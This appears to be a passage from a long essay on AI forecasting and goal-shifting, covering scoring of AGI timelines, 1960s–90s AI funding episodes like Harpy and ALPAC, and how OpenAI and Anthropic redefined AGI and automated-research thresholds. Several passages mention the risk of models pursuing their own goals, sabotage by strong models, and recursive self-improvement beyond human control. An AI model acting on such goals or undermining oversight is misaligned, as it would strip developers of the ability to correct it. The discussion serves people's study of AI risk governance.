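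The November revision was the most dramatic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They said their model had been wrong and listed possible explanations. They now gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028.

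A forecaster can have a reason for moving a date and still move it by the wrong amount. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people updated too quickly. METR's report concerned the automation of AI research, but the forecast also depended on whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else. Other fields may need data that is slow to collect, and the report had no evidence on that. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thinks many people should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own acceleration. If he is right, part of the update was a late response to evidence that was already available.

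### Whether constant updating makes a forecaster unfalsifiable

Since the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI has been 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 at different times. If AGI arrives in any of those years, he can point to a forecast that got it right. The ranges are also very wide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's 80 percent range for an automated coder as June 2027 to October 2070, which includes almost any arrival date in the next four decades. By comparison, Musk's guess of "around the end of next year" was easy to prove wrong.

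Updating a forecast doesn't erase the earlier ones, and each can be scored if it gave a probability and a date. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. If METR's estimate is right, the project's model would score at least 0.92 for its forecast of AI's effect on progress, close to the worst possible score of 1. But that estimate is rough, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

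Switching to the right answer at the last moment doesn't help much either if the judge counts every day a forecast stood. Suppose a forecaster says 10 percent for the first 90 days of a 100-day question and 90 percent for the last ten, and the event happens. The average score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent throughout. A forecaster who spreads the probability over decades will also score worse than one who concentrated it on the right year.

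The project has graded some of its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They had predicted a score of 85 percent on a software benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction. They also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a correct central curve.

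Second Thoughts disputed the grades, objecting that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's speedup of research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. The overall grade therefore depends heavily on which measures are averaged, but Second Thoughts could make this argument only because the project had published the separate figures. Musk's forecasts don't allow a similar argument because he rarely gives a numerical probability when he says "probably".

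The project's newer forecasts will be harder to score, because what a company "would rather" do with its engineers is hypothetical and outsiders may not see the strongest models. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warns that a verdict based on public evidence could come late if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems.

In August 2026 the authors also decided that their forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, though the project's supplementary materials implied the opposite. The assumption is reasonable for studying whether to slow AI down, but it also gives the authors Tetlock's third defence in advance, because after a miss they could say that the condition was not met. Stating the condition beforehand is much better than discovering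 it afterwards, but it would be better still to say how large a slowdown would excuse a miss. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, for instance, would excuse very little, since Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

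## Narrowing the goal in laboratories and state programmes, 1966 to 1993

From the 1960s to the early 1990s, AI researchers and the governments that funded them often narrowed their goals when forecasts failed. They settled for a program that understood a thousand spoken words when they had wanted ten thousand, or for computers that helped the translators they had hoped to replace. A forecaster can keep the same goal and move the date, but this is harder for a publicly funded laboratory because an official who has paid for five years of work may not want to pay for five more.

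In the best-documented case, researchers met their written targets and lost their funding anyway. The usual explanation, that researchers lost their funding because they promised too much and failed, doesn't fit this case. It does fit some others, and forecasts like Simon's and Minsky's make it easy to believe.

### A summer of computer vision

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, planned a project to occupy the laboratory's summer workers. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) aimed to build "a significant part of a visual system", complex enough to be a landmark in pattern recognition. This was a bit more modest than the version people in the field still joke about, in which MIT expected students to solve computer vision in one summer. The programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the regions, and then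 name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. He expected the first phase to end sometime in July.

The goal was still far too ambitious for one summer. More than four years later, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked for money to continue a vision project. By the end of the following year, in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) were writing about "micro-worlds", simplified settings such as a tabletop of toy blocks, where a program needs little information about anything else.

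The researchers seem to have narrowed this goal without a funder forcing them to. Papert's memo was an internal plan, and the laboratory's sponsor had asked for very little in writing. The laboratory was part of Project MAC, an MIT computing project. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI "with few specific objectives".

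### Machine translation and ALPAC

Machine translation had more demanding sponsors. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had spent about $20 million on it over roughly a decade when the foundation's director asked for a review. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had questioned Minsky's bets.

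ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It defined machine translation strictly, as a computer turning the original into useful text without any human translation or editing, so a rough draft that a person then corrected did not count. Correcting rough drafts was the obvious smaller goal, and its cost would have determined whether it was worth pursuing. Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, an account by a translation company, notes that the committee admitted it could not assess how difficult or expensive such corrections would be.

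The committee's report had only 34 pages, plus 90 pages of appendices. Hutchins (1996) notes that its title covered the use of computers in linguistics as well as translation, but that most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale machine translation. Researchers then divided the problem up. Klinger, in *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, wrote that "much narrower goals" had replaced machine translation, including letting a person use nearly ordinary language to search for information or solve a problem with a computer.

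Later writers often exaggerate the funding cuts. A standard AI textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, says the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. But when Nelson (1967) reported on the committee's work in *Science*, the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA still had projects, and Pangeanic adds that work continued at Wayne State University. Nelson did think the field was fading, and expected the report to weaken it further.

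### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, relied on Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in AI, to survey the whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill wrote that he had agreed to describe how AI looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking with researchers.

He was reviewing a field rather than a single programme, so there was no target, budget or deadline to judge it against. He divided the field into three parts: advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and work meant to connect the two, which consisted largely of building robots. He accepted the aims of the first two but doubted that the connecting work had a coherent purpose, and he was especially harsh about robots. He credited much of AI's success to older disciplines and complained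 that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had once promised.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contained Lighthill's survey and replies from four scientists. The council published it to encourage discussion before deciding on future funding. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the connecting work as basic research worth doing for its own sake. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, also defended the field. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI's main value was what it could reveal about the human mind, and suggested the name "cognitive science". According to one of the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, the government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report.

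### A thousand words by 1976

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times called ARPA) took almost the opposite approach with its Speech Understanding Research programme. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. Pierce, who also chaired a committee that advised Roberts against the project, said it was impossible to make a computer understand human speech. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, quotes a 1969 letter in which Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline".

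A study group under Allen Newell assessed what was feasible. The most ambitious version under consideration was a 10,000-word system that would work over the telephone by 1973. The group decided that three years was not enough, but that five years gave a reasonable chance of meeting much easier targets, including a 1,000-word vocabulary. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, and planned a second five-year project to follow. Most of the money went to five research groups, including one at Carnegie Mellon University.

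In this case, the experts narrowed the goal before anyone had failed to reach it, and they defined it in numbers. The main target was an error rate of less than 10 percent, counting only "semantic" errors, which are mistakes that would make the computer do the wrong thing. A system that misheard "the" as "a" but still fetched the right document had not made a semantic error.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system was ready in time for the demonstration in September 1976. Its designers had combined the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one large network in advance. As someone spoke, Harpy compared the sound with paths through the network, and at each step it kept only the best path and a few that matched almost as well. This design needed much less computing, but it limited Harpy to sentences its designers had allowed for.

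Reddy reported the results in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. He led the Carnegie Mellon team and had also sat on the study group that set the targets. The last column of the table below shows what a judge would still have had to decide.

| Measure | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 | Left to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | About 1,000 words | 1,011 words | Nothing |
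| Speakers | "Many" cooperative speakers of General American English | Three men and two women | Whether five is "many" |
| Adjustment to each speaker | "Slight" | 20 to 30 sample sentences from each | Whether this is slight |
| Conditions | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone | Very little |
| Task | Limited subject, highly artificial grammar | Document retrieval | How restrictive the grammar could be |
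| Semantic errors | Under 10 percent | 5 percent | Which sentences to test, and how |
| Computing needed per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions | Nothing |

The speed target assumed a machine that could carry out 100 million instructions a second and allowed it to take a few times as long as the speaker did. In 1976 Harpy ran on a much weaker computer, which managed about 0.35 million instructions a second and took 80 seconds to process each second of speech, so a three-second sentence took four minutes. That works out to 28 million instructions per second of speech, the figure in the table, which is less than a tenth of what the target allowed.

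Harpy met the targets under any fair interpretation. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), a summary by the programme's steering committee, also concluded that the five-year effort had shown speech understanding systems to be feasible. Reddy called the programme one of the few examples in AI of a five-year prediction fulfilled "on time and within budget".

The other systems did worse. Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's second system, made semantic errors in 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one. Reddy's introduction nevertheless describes its accuracy as similar to Harpy's. According to KubeDojo, the other two systems in the demonstration also missed the targets. The National Research Council says nobody ever tested one of them, which two of the contractors had built together.

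### Why DARPA stopped anyway

DARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years, partly because of a dispute over how the tests were handled. DARPA and the contractors had not agreed the details of the testing when the programme began, and the dispute left some researchers and some DARPA managers believing that the programme had failed.

People could disagree about even such precise targets. The study group, for example, had fixed the number of words but described the grammar only as highly artificial, so a team could make the task much easier without breaking the rules. The difficulty of recognizing speech depends largely on how many words could plausibly come next, and a restrictive grammar reduces this number however large the vocabulary is. IBM's speech researchers later called vocabulary size "practically useless" by itself as a measure of difficulty.

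J. C. R. Licklider, who had helped to set the targets and later ran the computing office, said instead that the programme had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* also reports that DARPA ended the project although the project had met its milestones, and that Licklider was disappointed.

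George Heilmeier became director of DARPA at the end of 1974. In the DARPA interview *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), he lists the questions he asked about every project, including how long it would take, what it would cost and what its "midterm and final exams" were. The speech programme had good answers to these, at least on paper. But he also asked what difference complete success would make to national security, and the 1971 targets did not address this. The priorities he took to the Secretary of Defense included aircraft that radar could hardly detect, ways of finding submarines, and lasers in space, and a system that retrieved documents for five people in a quiet room had little to do with any of them.

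By the spring of 1975, more than a year before the demonstration, Heilmeier was criticizing the speech work because no military service had agreed to take it over. He was more interested in computers that could pick out key words from a stream of speech. He had some reason to be impatient with the universities, as he recalled a visitor telling him that his job was just to get them the money, not to ask them to be accountable for results.

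DARPA's decision therefore makes sense even if Harpy passed every test. Roberts had wanted a system for 10,000 words and any speaker, and probably saw the 1,000-word system as a step toward it. Heilmeier wanted something the armed services would use. The researchers had agreed to neither goal, and Harpy was far from meeting either. In one test on strings of digits, Harpy's error rate rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when the system was not adjusted to each speaker, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone.

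Others thought DARPA had been wrong to set such targets at all. The National Research Council quotes the view that the programme's end showed the danger of imposing short-term goals on an undeveloped field. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Harpy, which met the short-term goals. It applies better to the decision to end the programme. The Dragon system, another product of the programme, used a statistical method that became central to speech recognition, and its designer later founded a company with his wife. In July 1997 the company launched a consumer dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for 26 years earlier.

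### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing programme. It had announced the programme the year before, committing $1 billion over a planned ten years. The broad aims were to advance machine intelligence and fast computers, pass university research on to industry, train more scientists and build the equipment they needed. DARPA also chose an application for each of three services: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

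These applications were supposed to provide the military customer that the earlier speech work had lacked. About 60 percent of the money went to industry. The benchmarks also became more ambitious. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* notes that the original ones included understanding speech in real time with a 10,000-word vocabulary, the size that Newell's group had rejected in 1971.

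The contractors had trouble meeting the programme's best-known milestones, in some cases because the AI did not work well enough and in others because they could not fit it into a larger system. The National Research Council says these problems helped to shift the emphasis in high-performance computing away from AI and towards work such as weather modelling and scientific visualization. DARPA had moved from a target too narrow to interest senior officers to applications that needed scientific advances nobody could schedule. The Apollo programme, by comparison, mostly drew on existing science.

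Speech research did better this time. DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance and held tests every year, which spread successful techniques quickly. Reddy's group demonstrated Sphinx in 1987, and his *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes it as the first system to accurately recognize large-vocabulary continuous speech from any speaker. Critics thought the annual tests discouraged researchers from trying unusual approaches.

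### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Early plans described computers that would converse with people, translate languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. The Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the work in 1982 and spent more than 50 billion yen on it over the decade. American concern about the project helped create a new research consortium in the United States.

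The project's researchers narrowed their work to computers with many processors that ran programs written as statements of logic. They built working machines, but these did not converse or translate as the early plans had described. The machines found little commercial use because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project ran for its full term and largely met its engineering goals, but it mostly abandoned its public ones.

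### Smaller goals and new names

Some researchers chose narrower problems before a funder required it. Work on DENDRAL, a program that deduced the structure of organic molecules, began in 1965, four years before Congress tightened the rules on military research. DENDRAL and later "expert systems" encoded specialists' knowledge of one subject as rules. Muehlhauser cites a historian of the field who says AI moved from general problem-solving to such programs during the 1970s, partly because general intelligence had turned out to be "very hard".

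Progress toward the new goal was much easier to show to customers. By 1986 one expert system was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders. But many of these systems stopped working well when knowledge or practice changed even slightly, and the name "expert" had led buyers to expect more. Some users began to call them "knowledge-based systems", which described the technology without claiming how good it was.

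Researchers also described existing systems in new ways. Hearsay-II had missed DARPA's error target, but Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues presented it in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as both a solution to speech understanding and a general framework for coordinating independent processes. The claim was sound. Hearsay-II's separate modules shared hypotheses through a common database called a "blackboard", and other AI researchers adopted the idea. Harpy, which met the target, had less influence on how people designed AI systems.

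By the 1990s many successful products contained AI that their users never noticed, because it was a small part of a larger program. Engineers had good technical reasons to build it this way, and it also let companies sell these products without promising a thinking machine.

### Whether broken promises caused the cuts

"AI winters" are periods when funding for AI and interest in it declined. People usually date the first to the mid-1970s and the second to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and often blame both on broken promises.

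It is not clear that the United States had a first AI winter. Muehlhauser found that some histories say it began around 1973, when DARPA's funding fell and Lighthill's report came out, while another calls the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The National Research Council says DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" when the agency tightened its management. But DARPA wanted more reports and more practical results in return.

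The main legal reason for narrowing the goal was the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in November 1969, during the Vietnam War. It limited the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use for specific military functions. Congress was responding to public concern about the military's influence over universities. This concern had little to do with AI's record, and the amendment affected other sciences too. Researchers soon emphasized usefulness in their proposals. A year after the amendment, Minsky and Papert told DARPA that their immediate goals included systems with "practical applications".

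The amendment can't be the whole explanation either. Roberts started the speech programme two years after it passed, so it evidently left room for research without a military customer. It also had no force in Britain, where Lighthill's judgement of the field's results mattered much more. His influence on the United States is uncertain. One historian says his report and a later American review led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular, but Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, said the report "didn't affect this country".

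Overpromising probably hurt AI research mainly by making officials less patient with it when they already had other reasons to save money or demand military results. Funders did not consistently punish failures and spare successes. MIT was still seeking money for vision research years after its summer project, and DARPA dropped speech research after Harpy had met its targets. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports are better evidence that broken promises led to cuts, though ALPAC also found that human translators were cheaper than machine translation when more than twenty people were going to read a document.

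The second winter had a large commercial cause. During the boom in expert systems, several companies sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, AI's main programming language. Sun Microsystems and others then developed general-purpose workstations so quickly that the market for LISP machines collapsed. Doubts about expert systems, which clearly arose partly from disappointed expectations, made matters worse. But federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share going to applied work rose from 58 to 69 percent. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell in 1988, from $44 million to $36 million.

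## Redefining the milestone

An organization can keep the name of a goal and change what counts as reaching it, as OpenAI did between announcing its research intern and reporting that it had one. This is harder to notice than a laboratory settling for a 1,000-word vocabulary when it had wanted 10,000 words, because the promise and the date look the same as before.

One way to judge a redefined milestone is to apply the old definition to today's evidence. If the result is the same under both definitions, the organization has probably just made itself clearer. Otherwise, whether it reached the milestone depends on the change in wording, and it needs a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the result. Sometimes the old definition is too vague to give any result, which is the usual defence for replacing it. It also helps to know what the organization stood to gain or lose from each result.

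### AGI at OpenAI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It did not say whether "most" referred to tasks, jobs or wages, whether physical work counted, or who would decide.

Little money depended on what counted as AGI until 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's licence came to cover only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached it. This kept AGI under the control of a nonprofit's board, but it also let the board cut off OpenAI's largest investor from OpenAI's best models by declaring them AGI.

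In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once it had built systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. Profits are much easier to measure than the ability to do "most economically valuable work", but the two can differ. A system that could do most people's jobs would fail the test if OpenAI had to sell it at a loss, while a very successful advertising business built on an ordinary chatbot might pass. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so the test made it likely that Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology for a long time.

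The companies changed the terms again when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

| Date | How to decide whether OpenAI has AGI | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The Charter's definition, with no procedure | OpenAI's account of its own mission |
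| From 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's licence, which excluded AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | How long Microsoft kept its access |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud, and its access to confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 at the latest |

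Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, so declaring AGI could no longer end Microsoft's access. In April 2026 the companies also stopped tying OpenAI's payments to AGI, and agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

OpenAI has not reached AGI by either definition. It has not made $100 billion in profit, and its systems do not outperform people at most economically valuable work if that includes nursing, plumbing and driving a forklift. Someone who counted only work done on a computer could make a better case, but in OpenAI's own research, models still failed or needed human help on most day-long tasks in September 2026. The revisions changed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI and what they would lose if it had. They look much more like bargaining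 between two companies than a response to a failed forecast, though the bargaining would have mattered less if AGI had still seemed decades away.

Sam Altman has meanwhile become less attached to the term AGI. In a February 2025 essay he called it "a weakly defined term", and said in a footnote that his use of it was not meant to alter the definitions in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it in so many ways. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on AGI at the time, and its mission still does.

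### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI improves itself quickly enough, other dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than anyone has planned for. The company has rewritten this threshold several times, according to its changelogs.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Anthropic's explanation |
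|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" | A new threshold, because such AI could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and AI that causes "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | To clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a comprehensive rewrite |
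| 3.1, April 2026 | A doubling in the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve | Readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubling that AI plausibly helped cause and that seems likely to lead to even faster progress, or AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost | To settle whether a steady pace of progress could count |

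The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) placed a model at the lower level if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior remote researcher. Such a model had to be secured against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher level, "dramatic acceleration", required at least enough security to keep state-level attackers from stealing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and made security of roughly that strength only a recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

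### What a doubling means

The April clarification matters more than it might seem to. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a company normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If its computing power still only triples, its algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

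Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would require researchers to work much more than three times as fast, because finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the two matter about equally. In that model, increasing labour alone speeds up progress by only the square root of the increase, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up was roughly four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten by now, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

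AI that only doubled researchers' productivity would therefore fall far short of Anthropic's current definition of the threshold. If the threshold in version 3.0 had referred to productivity, Anthropic would almost certainly have crossed it well before November 2026.

Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of the April change. On its website, it called the change a minor update that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it wrote much the same but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

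The July change addressed a different problem, which was how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because good ideas were running out, but AI tools made up the difference. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but a graph would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might just continue. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at a growing pace, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

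### Applying the older definitions

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

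Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company's models have improved a great deal since February, so under that rule it would probably have to treat the entry-level threshold as crossed today. Anthropic reached a different verdict about its models in August under the July wording. The practical difference is fairly small, because Anthropic already had the required level of security and had promised, while the old threshold was still in force, to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest new models.

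The comparison with version 3.0 is less clear. The current baseline is the faster of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The fastest period sets a higher bar than the average for 2018 to 2024, unless progress was equally fast throughout. Anthropic must now also find it plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. A company could meet the February definition and still fail one of these conditions.

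### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the first, in February 2026, it argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, with coarse answers, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

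Acceleration was the main issue by the time Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company rated this risk "low" but with less conviction than before, because its models had saturated its best tests based on research tasks. When every new model scores close to full marks, a test can no longer show how much better each one is.

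In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

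METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

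*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Describing 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2" was correct, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

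In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration, but believed that AI had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster pace. This is close to a case Anthropic had excluded five weeks before it published the report, in which AI sustains a trend without accelerating it.

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its estimate that progress had roughly doubled led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This conclusion doesn't contradict the reviewers, because the study covered progress up to October and the review was about July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR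 saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which is relevant to the condition Anthropic had set in July.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

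### The share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it had to describe its risks to investors. It filed the first version of its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the three versions:

- On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
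- On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- On November 10 it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and removed the sentence about current models.

METR's reports came out between the two amendments but can't fully explain the change, because Anthropic had described the threshold as imminent three days before they appeared. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

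The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment and the determination can both be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling of its pace that it either observes or expects. Anthropic explained in the prospectus that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

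A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But forecasts are harder than results for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Its firmest duties apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those it concludes have crossed this threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers such a model and has important redactions. The company has now met the threshold but has not said that any particular model has crossed it. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026)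 reports that it was also considering a policy change to preserve human control over the design of future models.

### Clarification or a moving threshold

Anthropic argues in its defence that its early definitions were impossible to measure, and considerable evidence supports this. "Significantly advance AI development" contains no number. An entry-level researcher's job is more concrete, but a model might do most of the job very well and the rest badly, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as "fully" automating it. Even after months of work with access to confidential data, METR could say only that it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the current threshold by July.

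Anthropic and its rivals face the charge that they change thresholds when their models get close to them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it shouldn't count. He also expects a company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold, even if it technically hasn't, when the model is obviously risky in the way the threshold was supposed to measure.

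The April revision is the easiest to defend, because Anthropic had written about "AI progress", and doubling progress is a more natural reading than doubling productivity. The February revision is harder to defend, because Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it. Under the old rules, such uncertainty was supposed to count against the company. In July, Anthropic settled a real question, but it chose the answer that made the threshold harder to cross, a week before the date for assessing its models in its next report.

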